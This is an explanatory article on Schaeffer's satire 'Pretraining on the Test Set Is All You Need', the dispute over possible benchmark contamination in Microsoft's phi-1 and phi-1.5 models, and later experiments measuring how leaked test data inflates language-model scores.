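# "Pretraining on the Test Set Is All You Need": Rylan Schaeffer's satire of benchmark contamination

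## June to September 2023: small models, textbook data and the dispute over phi-1.5

"Pretraining on the Test Set Is All You Need" is a short satirical paper that Rylan Schaeffer, a machine-learning researcher, posted online in September 2023. It describes phi-CTNL, a tiny language model that gets perfect test scores because its training data consists of the tests. Schaeffer was parodying phi-1.5, a small model that Microsoft Research had released earlier that month, whose scores matched those of models several times its size. Microsoft's researchers attributed the scores to the quality of their training data. Some outsiders suspected that the data contained the test questions, or material similar enough to them to make the scores misleading.

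### How test questions get into training data

A language model is a program that predicts text. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and uses a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to compute a probability for each possible next token. In pretraining, developers run an enormous body of text through the model and repeatedly adjust the parameters to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Many developers then fine-tune the model by training it for a shorter period on one particular kind of text.

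Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. The test set is the part of a benchmark reserved for scoring, and a model should not be trained on it. Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. A contaminated model may reproduce an answer it could not have worked out, and nobody can tell from the score alone whether it did.

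Four benchmarks matter for what follows:

- MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from school mathematics to law.
- GSM8K has grade-school arithmetic word problems that take several steps to solve.
- HumanEval has 164 short Python functions for the model to write from a description; the scorer runs the code to see whether it works.
- MATH has problems from high-school mathematics competitions.

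Leaks are likely because pretraining text and benchmarks both come largely from the public web. People copy test questions into code repositories, papers and forum posts, and crawlers collect those pages as training text. A dataset of a trillion tokens is too large for anyone to find and remove the questions by hand. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) searched open training collections, including RedPajama-Data-1T and StarCoder-Data, and found overlaps with 8 to 18 percent of HumanEval.

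The usual check for contamination is n-gram overlap. Software searches the training text for every run of n consecutive words in a test question. If n is 13, thirteen identical words in a row count as a match. Yang and colleagues note that the developers of GPT-4, PaLM and Llama all relied on this kind of string matching. It takes little computation and catches verbatim copies, but it can flag unrelated questions that share a stock phrase, and it misses reworded questions with the same answer.

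A canary is a unique string that the makers of a benchmark put in its files so that developers can filter out any document that contains it. If a trained model can reproduce the string anyway, the files probably got into the training data. Canaries don't work when someone copies a question without the string, for example by pasting it into a forum.

### Phi-1

In June 2023, Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft Research published *Textbooks Are All You Need*, which introduced phi-1, a 1.3-billion-parameter (1.3B) model for writing Python. They built it on the premise that most code on the web makes poor teaching material, because a typical file depends on other files or only sets constants and configures buttons. They wanted data that was clear, self-contained and instructive, like a good textbook.

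About 6B tokens came from existing code. GPT-4 rated about 100,000 samples for their value to a student learning to program, and the team trained a classifier on those ratings to pick the better files from a collection of over 35B tokens. With filtering alone, a smaller, 350-million-parameter model scored 17.7 percent on HumanEval, compared with 12.2 percent using the unfiltered files, and took fewer training steps. GPT-3.5 then wrote just under 1B tokens of Python textbooks. It also wrote CodeExercises, about 180 million tokens of small exercises with solutions. Researchers call such machine-written training text synthetic data. By default, a model tends to write the same exercise repeatedly, so the team varied the topics and intended readers of the textbooks and the function names in the exercises.

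Phi-1 solved 50.6 percent of HumanEval on the first attempt, a startling score for a model pretrained in four days on eight graphics processors. StarCoder, an open code model with 15.5B parameters and a trillion tokens of training data, solved 33.6 percent, or 40.8 percent with a helpful prompt. GPT-4 scored higher than phi-1, at 67 percent, as did WizardCoder, a 16B-parameter model, at 57.3 percent.

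The most surprising gain came from the last step of training. The model scored 29 percent on HumanEval after pretraining, and seven hours of fine-tuning on CodeExercises added another twenty-odd points. Each exercise pairs a description of a Python function with the code that completes it, the same format as a HumanEval problem. Gunasekar and colleagues expected that readers would suspect contamination and tested for it in several ways.

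### Phi-1's contamination tests

A search for 13-word overlaps matched four HumanEval problems to entries in CodeExercises, but all four matches were false alarms. In one case, two unrelated problems happened to define the frequency of an integer with the same sentence. The search also missed real duplicates. An exercise on finding the two closest holes on a line is worded differently from a HumanEval problem on finding the two closest numbers in a list, but the solutions are the same code with the variables renamed.

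So the team compared programs by two other measures. One was the distance between their embeddings, lists of numbers that a model computes to represent what a piece of code is about. The other was the match between their syntax trees, which record a program's structure but not its names or comments. The researchers deleted every exercise that was too similar to a HumanEval problem, retrained phi-1 on the rest, and scored it again. They deleted 42,500 of the 879,500 exercises at a match threshold of 0.95, and 354,000 at the much looser threshold of 0.8. They also divided the HumanEval problems by whether each had a close match in the original exercises.

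| Threshold | HumanEval problems | phi-1 | phi-1 retrained on pruned data | StarCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 71 with a close match | 81.7% | 74.6% | 57.7% |
| 0.95 | 93 without | 26.9% | 32.3% | 29.0% |
| 0.95 | all 164 | 50.6% | 50.6% | 41.5% |
| 0.8 | 116 with a close match | 59.5% | 52.6% | 45.7% |
| 0.8 | 48 without | 29.2% | 27.1% | 31.2% |
| 0.8 | all 164 | 50.6% | 45.1% | 41.5% |

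Near-copies of test questions in CodeExercises do not explain phi-1's headline score, despite the drop from 81.7 to 26.9 percent. StarCoder, which never trained on CodeExercises, also did about twice as well on the problems with close matches, so those must be easier or more commonplace, the kind that anyone writing practice exercises would think of. When the team removed the closest matches from the exercises, phi-1's total did not change, as it solved five fewer of the 71 problems with close matches and five more of the other 93.

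The comparison with StarCoder is less favourable to phi-1. Its original lead was 15 problems out of 164. At the 0.95 threshold, phi-1 was 17 ahead on the problems with close matches and two behind on the rest, so the whole lead came from questions that resembled its exercises. After the heaviest pruning, the lead shrank to six problems, 74 against 68. Gunasekar and colleagues call this "a large margin", which is generous, although some of the fall may reflect the loss of 40 percent of the practice material. Still, phi-1 roughly matched a model twelve times larger on unfamiliar problems, which is a real achievement, and Yang and colleagues found HumanEval overlaps in StarCoder's own training collection too.

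As a further check, a separate team with no access to the exercises or the finished model wrote 50 deliberately odd problems, and GPT-4 graded the answers. Phi-1 scored 52 percent and StarCoder 51. The paper calls phi-1's score significantly higher, though the gap is one point. It also says the models rank the same as on HumanEval, but StarCoder overtook phi-1-small, the 350-million-parameter version, which had beaten it on HumanEval by 45 percent to 34. GPT-4's grades measure something different from running the code, as HumanEval does, so the sizes of the gaps on the two tests are not strictly comparable. Still, the new problems are much stronger evidence that phi-1 can program than that it programs better than StarCoder.

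The team ran its overlap and pruning tests only on the fine-tuning exercises, not on the 6B tokens of web code or the synthetic textbooks, so the pruning would not have removed a leak in either. The exercises also resemble the benchmark in a way that pruning cannot remove. They consist of some 880,000 small Python functions with descriptions, which are practice for a benchmark of 164 such functions even if no two coincide. Preparing a model for the kind of question in a benchmark, without using the test questions themselves, is now known as training on the test task. It is legitimate in a way that contamination is not, and the fine-tuned phi-1 also improved at tasks its exercises never covered, such as writing simple games with the Pygame library. But it makes comparisons with a model that had no such practice hard to interpret.

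### Phi-1.5

On 11 September 2023 the same group extended the method from code to common sense and general knowledge in *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (Li, Bubeck and colleagues, 2023). They kept phi-1's architecture and its 7B tokens of data, and added roughly 20B tokens of new synthetic text. They seeded this text with 20,000 chosen topics and included samples of web text in the prompts to make the output more varied. Phi-1's 6B tokens of filtered code were the only training text not written by a machine.

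Phi-1.5 did about as well as models of 7B to 13B parameters on common-sense benchmarks. Its score on GSM8K, an arithmetic benchmark, stood out much more. It got 40.2 percent, compared with 14.6 percent for Meta's Llama2-7B and 50.9 percent for the far larger Llama-65B. A version that the researchers trained on filtered web text alone, with no synthetic data, scored under 3 percent on the same test.

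That last comparison shows that the synthetic text made an enormous difference, but not why. Textbooks that teach arithmetic well would produce such a jump, and so would textbooks full of GSM8K questions. The comparison with other companies' models is also complicated, because Li and colleagues mark only the scores of phi-1.5 and its web-enhanced version "via coding", meaning that the model answered by writing a program. A model trained heavily on Python has an advantage if it can use a program to do the arithmetic.

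The phi-1.5 report has no contamination study like the one the group did for phi-1. It includes no overlap search, no pruning and no freshly written arithmetic problems. Benchmark questions could have leaked into the new training data in at least two ways. The web samples in the prompts could have contained them, or the model that wrote the text could have reproduced them from its own training. There is precedent for the second, since Yang and colleagues found HumanEval overlaps in a synthetic dataset written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

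One piece of evidence against wholesale contamination is phi-1.5's MMLU score of 37.6 percent, which was below Llama2-7B's 45.3 percent. A model trained on every popular test set would presumably have scored higher. But the MMLU result doesn't show that the GSM8K score in particular was free of contamination.

### Susan Zhang's objection

Susan Zhang, the first author of the paper on Meta's OPT language models, made the accusation in posts on X. According to Pratyush Maini, a machine-learning researcher who wrote a separate critique of phi-1.5, the model solved mathematics problems flawlessly when Zhang laid them out as the benchmark does, but made mistakes when the layout changed slightly. Sebastian Raschka gives the same account in *LLM Business and Busyness*, an issue of a newsletter on AI research, and adds that the model started to hallucinate after the changes. Zhang concluded that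 phi-1.5 had memorised test questions, and called on Microsoft to publish its training data so that others could check.

The authors responded at the time, according to Maini, who does not go into the exchange. The group returned to the subject on 12 December 2023 in Microsoft Research's announcement of Phi-2, the successor to phi-1.5. Microsoft Research acknowledged that many public benchmarks might leak into training data, pointed to the "extensive decontamination study" of phi-1, and argued that the best way to judge a model is to try it on concrete uses. On Microsoft's private test sets, Phi-2 beat Mistral-7B, from the French company Mistral AI, which in turn beat the Llama-2 models. This ranking broadly agreed with the public results.

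This is a reasonable defence of Phi-2, as far as outsiders can judge without seeing the tests. It does little to defend phi-1.5, because the phi-1 study covered Python exercises and HumanEval, while Zhang's complaint was about arithmetic and a model trained on 20B tokens of new data.

Zhang's evidence is suggestive but falls well short of proof, because narrow training data would also make a model depend on the exact form of a question, as memorisation would. Gunasekar and colleagues had already described this fragility in phi-1, on requests that didn't come from any benchmark. Phi-1 could write a neural network with three layers but failed when they asked for four, though it tended to succeed when they put the line "import torch" at the top of the same request. They suspected that the short prompts in their exercises were the cause. Outside users met something similar in phi-1.5. In *Prompt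 for GSM8K evaluations*, a user posting as dayvidwang asked Microsoft for the exact prompt behind the model's GSM8K score, after every prompt they had tried gave a much lower score.

New questions in the old format would separate the two explanations, because a model that had memorised the test set would do badly on them, while one that only needed a familiar layout would do well. Hugh Zhang, Da and colleagues later wrote such a set and tested Phi models on it in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). Nobody had one in the autumn of 2023, and Raschka concluded that there was no good way to tell whether a model had trained on test data, especially since most companies no longer disclosed their training data.

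### Maini's objection

Maini thought the argument about leaked questions was a distraction from a subtler problem. Textbooks are all you need, Maini remarks, "if you know which exam you are preparing for". Someone who knows which topics a benchmark covers can ask a language model to write textbooks about them, train a new model on those textbooks and get a high score without any test questions entering the training data.

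Maini does not accuse Microsoft of doing this on purpose. The suspicion rests on Li and colleagues' description of their work, where they credit "strategic topic selection" and "a deep understanding of knowledge gaps". If they found those gaps by looking at benchmark results, filling them would have fitted the data to the benchmarks, even unintentionally. The format of the data raises a similar worry. Because Microsoft describes phi-1.5 as best suited to prompts in question-and-answer, chat and code formats, Maini infers that its pretraining data contained a good deal of question-and-answer text. Li and colleagues partly agree, tentatively attributing the model's ability to follow instructions to the exercises and answers in the synthetic textbooks. The older models it was compared with had no similar preparation.

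To test phi-1.5 outside the benchmarks, Maini measured its perplexity on the Pile, a large collection of text from many sources. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. Phi-1.5's average was 2.1 times worse than OPT-1.3B's and 3.5 times worse than Llama2-7B's, though phi-1.5 easily beats OPT-1.3B, a model of the same size, on common-sense tests. It was competitive only on the sections from GitHub and Stack Exchange, which resemble the code in its training data.

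Maini concedes that this comparison is somewhat unfair, since phi-1.5 learned from synthetic prose and the Pile is mostly the writing of real people. The second experiment was meant to suit phi-1.5. GPT-4 wrote 120 short items about internet slang, such as the meaning of "GTG", and Maini scored the models' completions with BLEU, which measures how closely a text's wording matches a reference answer. Falcon-RW-1B, a web-trained model of similar size, scored 0.228 and phi-1.5 scored 0.158. By contrast, phi-1.5 is well ahead of Falcon-RW-1B on all five common-sense benchmarks in Li and colleagues' report.

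Few subjects would favour a model trained on the web more than slang, and the test was small and rough, with 120 items scored by a measure that rewards matching words. The two experiments show that phi-1.5's strength was uneven and that the unevenness followed its training data. They cannot show that anyone chose the topics with the benchmarks in mind. The list of 20,000 topics would have largely settled that question, but Li and colleagues did not include it in their report.

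## The satire of September 2023 and its reception

Schaeffer posted the three-page paper, labelled "satire", to arXiv, where machine-learning researchers share papers before peer review. It is dated 13 September 2023, two days after the phi-1.5 report. This description relies on the paper's abstract. Phi-CTNL, whose name sounds like "fictional", has 1 million parameters and fewer than 100,000 tokens of training data, all from evaluation benchmarks. Phi-1.5 had 1,300 times as many parameters and at least 270,000 times as much training data. Schaeffer nevertheless claims that phi-CTNL achieves perfect benchmark scores, improves faster than a power law, and shows a "grokking-like" ability to predict the benchmarks' canaries.

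### What each claim imitates

The title adapts *Textbooks Are All You Need*, a paper by Microsoft researchers, replacing textbooks with the test set. The Microsoft title was itself a play on "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most language models.

The training data is a joke about data quality. Microsoft's researchers used "quality" to mean text that would teach a student well. If quality instead means whatever raises benchmark scores, the benchmark itself is the highest-quality data, and a developer who keeps selecting data to raise scores ends up training on the benchmark, as phi-CTNL does.

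The power law refers to scaling laws, the finding that a language model's prediction error falls roughly in proportion to N^(−α), where N is the number of parameters and α is a small positive number. Each doubling of N therefore multiplies the error by the same factor, 2^(−α), and further gains require steadily more parameters. Gunasekar and colleagues had presented phi-1 as showing that good data could break these laws. A model that memorises the test breaks them trivially, because once it is large enough to store the answers, its error on the test drops to zero, which a power law never reaches.

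Grokking is a delayed and abrupt improvement, first named in experiments where small networks memorised examples of arithmetic and only much later began to solve examples they had not seen. Schaeffer uses the word for phi-CTNL's most impressive new ability, predicting canaries. A canary is an arbitrary string, so no knowledge of mathematics or law helps a model predict it, and a model that can do so must have memorised it from contaminated training data. The claim also imitates reports of surprising abilities in small models, such as the statement by Li and colleagues that phi-1.5 shares many traits with much larger models. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) have since found a real counterpart in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, a model that reproduced HumanEval problems down to a typo.

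### Could phi-CTNL work?

The abstract describes a model with one million parameters and a training set of 100,000 tokens. A model of that size could probably memorise 100,000 tokens, but that many tokens could not contain all the popular benchmarks, or even MMLU alone.

The best evidence on storage comes from Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), who trained small transformers on sequences of random tokens in *How much do language models memorize?*. Random text has no patterns to learn, so a model can predict it better than chance only by memorising it. A token drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048 carries log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits. To measure how much a model had memorised, they took the total information in the dataset and subtracted the bits still needed to encode it with the trained model's help. They enlarged the dataset until that figure stopped rising, at about 3.6 bits per parameter.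 One of their models, with 1.06 million parameters, was almost exactly the size of phi-CTNL and stored about 3.75 million bits.

At 11 bits each, 100,000 random tokens need 1.1 million bits, less than a third of that capacity. With a vocabulary of 50,000, they would need about 1.56 million bits, which still fits. Benchmark questions should need less, because ordinary language is much more predictable than random tokens.

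The estimate depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.78 bits per parameter from similar experiments with random labels on another family of transformers. At that rate a million parameters would hold some 785,000 bits, too few for 100,000 random tokens, though perhaps enough for real questions. A perfect score also doesn't require word-for-word recall, because the model only has to recognise each question and give the right answer. The answer to a four-option question is two bits.

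The experiments also undermine the grokking claim. On real text, Morris and colleagues found that models began to generalise only once the dataset exceeded their capacity. Phi-CTNL's capacity would exceed its dataset, so it would have little pressure to do anything except memorise.

The data budget is a much bigger problem. MMLU's test set has 14,042 questions, so 100,000 tokens would allow about seven per question, including the four options and the answer. Even one of the shorter questions, "What type of meat is on a traditional Reuben sandwich?", has ten words before the options. At a more realistic 100 tokens per question, the dataset would cover 1,000 questions, or 7 percent of MMLU. HumanEval would fit easily, with about 600 tokens for each of its 164 problems. This is only arithmetic on the figures in an abstract, and the figures in a satire don't have to be consistent. But if the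 perfect scores include MMLU, phi-CTNL would need a larger training set, though still a tiny one compared with those of real models.

### Real models trained on the tests

In November 2023 two groups ran versions of the joke with real models. Neither paper cites Schaeffer.

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Make Your LLM an Evaluation Benchmark Cheater*, took four existing models, including phi-1.5 and the equally small GPT-Neo-1.3B, and trained them further on material from 16 benchmarks. They added the material in steps, starting with practice questions supplied with MMLU, then the official training sets of the other benchmarks, then the exact prompts used in testing, and finally the test sets. They compared the results with LLaMA-65B, a model fifty times the size of phi-1.5 that did not get this extra training. The table gives some of the scores, in percent, from before the extra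 training and after the last step.

| Benchmark | phi-1.5 before | phi-1.5 after | GPT-Neo before | GPT-Neo after | LLaMA-65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 42.9 | 75.1 | 24.0 | 52.3 | 64.5 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 45.0 | 92.9 | 23.3 | 70.3 | 52.3 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 38.4 | 94.2 | 21.4 | 63.2 | 38.4 |
| GSM8K | 28.5 | 22.8 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 48.9 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 31.6 | 5.0 | 30.4 | 12.2 | 65.8 |

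After training on the leaked test sets, phi-1.5 beat LLaMA-65B on 10 of the 16 benchmarks and GPT-Neo beat LLaMA-65B on eight. Zhou and colleagues write that the 1.3B models won on most tasks, which is true of phi-1.5 but not of GPT-Neo. Both models' scores were also far below phi-CTNL's perfect scores, and phi-1.5 got worse at GSM8K after training on its test questions. Phi-1.5 still trailed LLaMA-65B on six benchmarks, five of which required it to write out its reasoning or compose an answer freely. Most of the leaked questions were multiple-choice or yes/no, so the training may have taught it to answer without working anything out.

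Some scores rose even without training on the test questions. GPT-Neo had been trained on very little Chinese, yet its score on a Chinese reading test rose from 24.2 to 48.6 percent after it was trained on the official training sets. After phi-1.5 was trained on the training sets and the test prompts, it outscored LLaMA-65B on both levels of RACE, a benchmark built from English exams for Chinese pupils. Maini had suspected something similar of the original phi-1.5.

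Llama-2-7B got worse at HumanEval, which was not among the leaked benchmarks, after it trained on the official training sets. Its score fell from 26.8 to 8.5 percent, counting a problem as solved if any of ten attempts worked. A developer would probably notice such a drop. However, the team trained the models on leaked data alone, after pretraining had finished. An accidental leak would be a tiny part of a huge dataset, and the team warns that the results might be different in that case. They lacked the computing power to find out. Schaeffer was among the researchers who later ran experiments of that kind.

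Schaeffer's parody is not evidence of what Microsoft did. He invented a model trained only on tests, whereas the dispute over phi-1.5 was about whether test questions had slipped into 27B tokens of other text. A defender of Microsoft could fairly object that the joke makes the crudest version of the accusation look like the natural one. Results from Zhou and colleagues also somewhat support Microsoft. Phi-1.5 gained more than 45 points on ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA after they trained it on the questions, so it is unlikely to have memorised most of them beforehand. The same inference cannot be made for GSM8K, the benchmark at the centre of Susan Zhang's complaint, because training on the leaked questions lowered the score there. Before that training, phi-1.5 scored 28.5 percent on GSM8K when it reasoned in words, well below the 40.2 percent that Li and colleagues reported when it answered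 by writing programs.

### Rephrasing the test

The other group was Yang and colleagues at LMSYS, which ran Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes. They asked whether training on rewritten test questions could inflate a model's score. They had a strong language model such as GPT-4 rewrite each question without changing its meaning, and repeated the step if software found n-gram overlap with the original. For HumanEval, the rewriting changed the names, style and structure of the code. The team then trained Llama-2-13B on the rewritten MMLU and GSM8K questions, and CodeLlama-13B, a version of Llama 2 specialised for programming, on the rewritten HumanEval problems.

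| Benchmark | Original model | Trained on rephrased test | Trained on exact test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 54.8% | 85.9% | 100% |
| GSM8K | 28.7% | 95.3% | 100% |
| HumanEval | 36.0% | 81.1% | 100% |

In the right-hand column, real models 13,000 times as large as phi-CTNL match its perfect score. The middle column is more worrying because a much weaker model beat GPT-4's 67 percent on HumanEval, and the weaker model's training data still passed the standard contamination check. Translating the test did little to prevent high scores, since Llama-2-13B scored 80.9 percent on MMLU in English after training on the questions and options in Chinese.

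In a separate test of detection methods, a search for ten-word overlaps caught none of the rephrased questions. This was nearly inevitable, because the team had kept rewriting questions until they passed such a check. The result shows that the check is easy to evade deliberately, but not how often accidental copies escape it. The team's own detector did far better. It used embeddings to find the training items most similar to each test question, then asked GPT-4 whether they were really the same question.

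Rephrased test questions also appear in training data when nobody is trying to hide them. The detector found versions of 769 of the 5,000 MATH test problems in MathInstruct, a popular dataset for training models in mathematics, and versions of 79 in MATH's own training set. In one pair, the test problem is to find how many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11, and the training problem is to find how many positive three-digit numbers are divisible by 11.

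### Echoes and citations

The satire's reception is clearest in later research papers, which mostly borrow its title or cite it in passing. In October 2023, Sainz, Campos and colleagues treated the subject seriously in *NLP Evaluation in trouble*, calling training on the test split the worst kind of contamination and arguing that researchers should measure contamination separately for every benchmark. A month later, Yang and colleagues announced their study in a blog post that explained their high scores with the line "rephrasing the test set is all you need!" They don't mention Schaeffer, and "all you need" was a common enough phrase that the resemblance may be a coincidence.

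*Training on the Benchmark Is Not All You Need* (Ni, Kong and colleagues, 2024) has a similar title and proposes a way to detect contamination. Four answer options can appear in 24 orders, and a model that has never seen a question should have no strong preference among them. If the model assigns the highest probability to the original order, the method counts the question as leaked. The researchers tested this on 1,000 MMLU questions after training Llama-2-7B once on half of them. The method flagged 62 percent of the questions in that half and about a fifth of the others. Some of the flags in the untrained half may have been correct, since Meta had found that over 10 percent of MMLU's test samples were highly contaminated in Llama 2's data. When the researchers applied the method to 35 open models, Alibaba's Qwen family showed the most leakage.

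Cao and Zhao (2025) answer the satire directly in *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need*. They replace ordinary question-answering with a debate in which one model defends the official answer, another argues for a different one, and a third judges without knowing which answer is correct. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B on the test questions, its accuracy rose from 50 to 82 percent, but it did worse in debates. The test had only 50 questions, so the rise was 16 more correct answers. The worse debate results may partly reflect the general damage that Zhou and colleagues saw after similar training.

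Cao and Zhao write that Schaeffer "satirically" demonstrated that a model can get perfect scores by training on test data. This slightly overstates what the satire did, because its model was invented and its results are not evidence. The experiments of November 2023 are a better citation for the claim.

Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025) also cite the satire in *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models*, listing it without comment among serious papers on whether scores reflect a model's true performance. They found benchmarks more informative than phi-CTNL might suggest. Across four Llama 2 chat models, scores on most of the 160 benchmarks and subtests rose and fell with the preferences of more than 2,000 human annotators. But four models from a single developer are a narrow sample, and comparing them could not reveal contamination that gave one developer an advantage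 over another.

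## 2024 to 2026: experiments on how much leaked test data raises scores

In 2024 Hugh Zhang's team at Scale AI, a company that produces data for training and testing models, created new test questions, which the dispute over phi-1.5 had lacked. Their test, GSM1k, has 1,205 word problems in the style of GSM8K. Human writers, working without language models, looked at three GSM8K problems at a time and wrote an original one that took a similar number of steps to solve. Other workers solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any problem for which the two answers differed. The team then removed problems until the answers were about as large as GSM8K's, because models make more mistakes with large numbers.

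Zhang and colleagues checked in several ways how well GSM1k matched GSM8K. People asked to pick out the one GSM1k problem among four GSM8K problems succeeded 21.8 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 GSM1k problems or 4.1 GSM8K problems. GSM1k is, if anything, slightly easier, so a lower score on it probably doesn't reflect harder questions.

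| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Drop in points (before rounding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8.0 |
| phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% | 6.3 |
| phi-1.5 | 32.4% | 27.4% | 5.1 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 59.1% | 55.7% | 3.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 39.1% | 36.4% | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% | −0.1 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | 0.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | −2.2 |

The largest drop among some 60 models was 8 points. Nearly all the Phi and Mistral models did worse on the new questions, while the leading models of the time did about equally well on both sets. The evidence against Mistral is weaker than that against phi-1.5. When the team used a second prompt, whose worked examples did not come from GSM8K, phi-1.5 still dropped 5 points but Mistral-7B dropped only about one.

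Phi-1.5 kept about 85 percent of its score on questions it could not have seen, so it had learned a good deal of arithmetic and was not just reciting answers. But the drop is too large to be chance, and something in its training probably favoured GSM8K. The test doesn't settle the dispute over phi-1.5's 40.2 percent score, because Zhang and colleagues had the model reason in words instead of writing programs.

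A model tends to assign higher probability to text it has trained on, so to test whether leaks explained the drops, the researchers compared each model's drop with the probability it gave to GSM8K's test questions and solutions. The rank correlation was 0.36, where 1 is a perfect match. (The abstract labels this figure r², but the analysis treats it as a plain correlation, which would account for only about 13 percent of the variation in ranks.) Math-Shepherd, a version of Mistral tuned for mathematics, dropped 7.2 points despite giving the test set a fairly low probability. The Llemma models gave it a high probability and barely dropped, although their developers had found a few GSM8K questions in the training data.

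Zhang and colleagues conclude that leakage is "likely not the full story". Developers may also collect training data that resembles a benchmark, which is close to what Maini suspected of phi-1.5, or release whichever version of a model scores best on the benchmark. Zhang's team doubts that Mistral cleaned the data only for its largest model, and thinks it more likely that strong models can solve such problems whether or not they have seen them. If so, a small drop is weak evidence of clean data, because a model that can already solve most of the problems gains little from a leak.

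### Leaks that a model forgets

GSM1k compares finished models, most of which have secret training data, so researchers who want to measure the effect of a leak have to plant one. For *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024), Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues trained models of 124M to 1.6B parameters from scratch and scattered questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks through the training text. Some questions appeared four times, others up to 144 times, and another 10,000 never appeared. They measured the effect of the leak as the difference in accuracy between the questions a model had seen and the ones it hadn't.

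The first set of models was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. DeepMind researchers found that this ratio, known as the Chinchilla ratio, makes the best use of a fixed computing budget.

| Parameters | Never seen | Seen 4 times | Seen 12 times | Seen 144 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124M | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
| 350M | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 95.5% |
| 774M | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 96.1% |
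| 1.6B | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

Four appearances raised the two larger models' scores by about 15 points, a serious distortion. The effect was much weaker in overtrained models, meaning those trained well beyond the Chinchilla ratio. Developers usually overtrain because it makes a small model better without making it more expensive to run. Twelve appearances added 18 points to the score of a 124M model trained on twice the Chinchilla amount of data, but made no measurable difference when the model was trained on 15 times the Chinchilla amount.

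The model was forgetting the leaked questions. In another run, the team put all of them into one early stretch of training and then continued with clean text. After five more Chinchilla amounts, even the questions that had appeared 144 times had no advantage. But when the team kept reusing the same 100 million tokens of clean text instead of adding new text, part of the leak's effect on the model's predictions remained. The model also remembered questions spread evenly through training better than questions bunched near the end.

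Bordt and colleagues found the same pattern in OLMo-7B, a larger model with public training data. They inserted four benchmarks four times each partway through its training, which raised its accuracy by 17 points on average. After 13 percent of the remaining training, 87 percent of that gain had disappeared.

Weight decay explains part of this forgetting. At every step, the usual training algorithm multiplies each parameter by 1 − γλ, where γ is the learning rate and λ is a small constant. The contribution of an old update therefore shrinks to roughly e^(−λS) of its original size, where S is the sum of the learning rates since then. In the experiments, models forgot faster than this formula predicts, so Bordt and colleagues used it as a cautious estimate for training runs too large for them to repeat. They concluded that Llama 3 405B, Meta's largest model of 2024, had probably forgotten the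 first tenth of its data.

That claim does not cover the other nine-tenths. The largest models are also less overtrained than smaller ones. Fifteen trillion tokens is over ten times the Chinchilla amount for the 70B version of Llama 3, but less than twice the amount for a 405B model. Bordt and colleagues also cite an overlap analysis in which Meta estimated that contamination might have added as much as 14 points to Llama 3's score on HellaSwag, one of the seven benchmarks in their experiments.

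### Capacity, incentive and dose

Schaeffer later studied contamination in earnest. In *The Contamination Paradox*, Schaeffer, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to explain why leaks had large effects in some experiments and none in others. They argue that memorisation depends on a model's capacity (its number of parameters) and its incentive (how much memorising the test would reduce its training loss, the average error that training tries to minimise). They borrow "dose" from medicine for the share of the training tokens that comes from the benchmark.

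A rough calculation shows why the dose, meaning the test set's share of the training tokens, matters. If the dose is d and the model's loss on the test set is 3, memorising the test set perfectly lowers the average loss by 3d. At a dose of 2 percent, that is a substantial reduction of 0.06. At 0.001 percent, it is only 0.00003, and almost any other improvement would lower the loss more. Overtraining on clean text lowers the dose, which would explain the weaker effects that Bordt and colleagues found.

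The leaked questions' share of the training text can't be the whole explanation, though. Reusing old text lowers that share just as much as adding new text, but Bordt and colleagues found lasting forgetting only with new text. The share also doesn't reflect when the leaked questions appeared in training.

### Schaeffer's experiments with MATH

Most earlier experiments used multiple-choice questions, where the model only has to rate the right option above a few others. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) studied contamination when a model has to write out a solution. They trained models of 34M, 62M, 93M, 153M and 344M parameters from scratch at the Chinchilla ratio of training tokens to parameters. They mixed between 0 and 3,162 full copies of the MATH test set into the web text, removing an equal amount of web text to keep the total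 constant.

With up to 10 replicas, the models scored about as badly as those with none. At about 100, scores jumped to near their maximum. This is the closest anyone has come to building phi-CTNL by pretraining, but the models solved almost none of the problems when the team reworded them or changed their numbers, whatever the number of replicas. Yang and colleagues found that training on reworded questions raises scores on the originals. The two findings are compatible because Yang's model had 13 billion parameters and was already competent, while Schaeffer's models could not do competition mathematics at all and had little to rely on except recall.

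The replica counts are easy to misread without knowing their share of the training data. 100 replicas of the MATH test set, at about 1.4M tokens each, made up 2 percent of the about 6.9B tokens the 344M-parameter model trained on.

| Replicas of MATH | Share of data, 34M model (0.68B tokens) | Share of data, 344M model (6.9B tokens) | Share of a 15-trillion-token corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.02% | 0.00001% |
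| 10 | 2% | 0.2% | 0.0001% |
| 100 | 21% | 2% | 0.001% |
| 316 | 65% | 6% | 0.003% |

To reach 2 percent of a corpus the size of Llama 3's, a developer would have to include the MATH test set more than 200,000 times, which would not happen by accident. But the threshold varies, because larger models need a smaller share of test data and multiple-choice tests are easier to contaminate. Bordt's 774M-parameter model gained 15 points when each question appeared four times, which made up roughly 0.01 percent of the training data. Nobody has run such an experiment on a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

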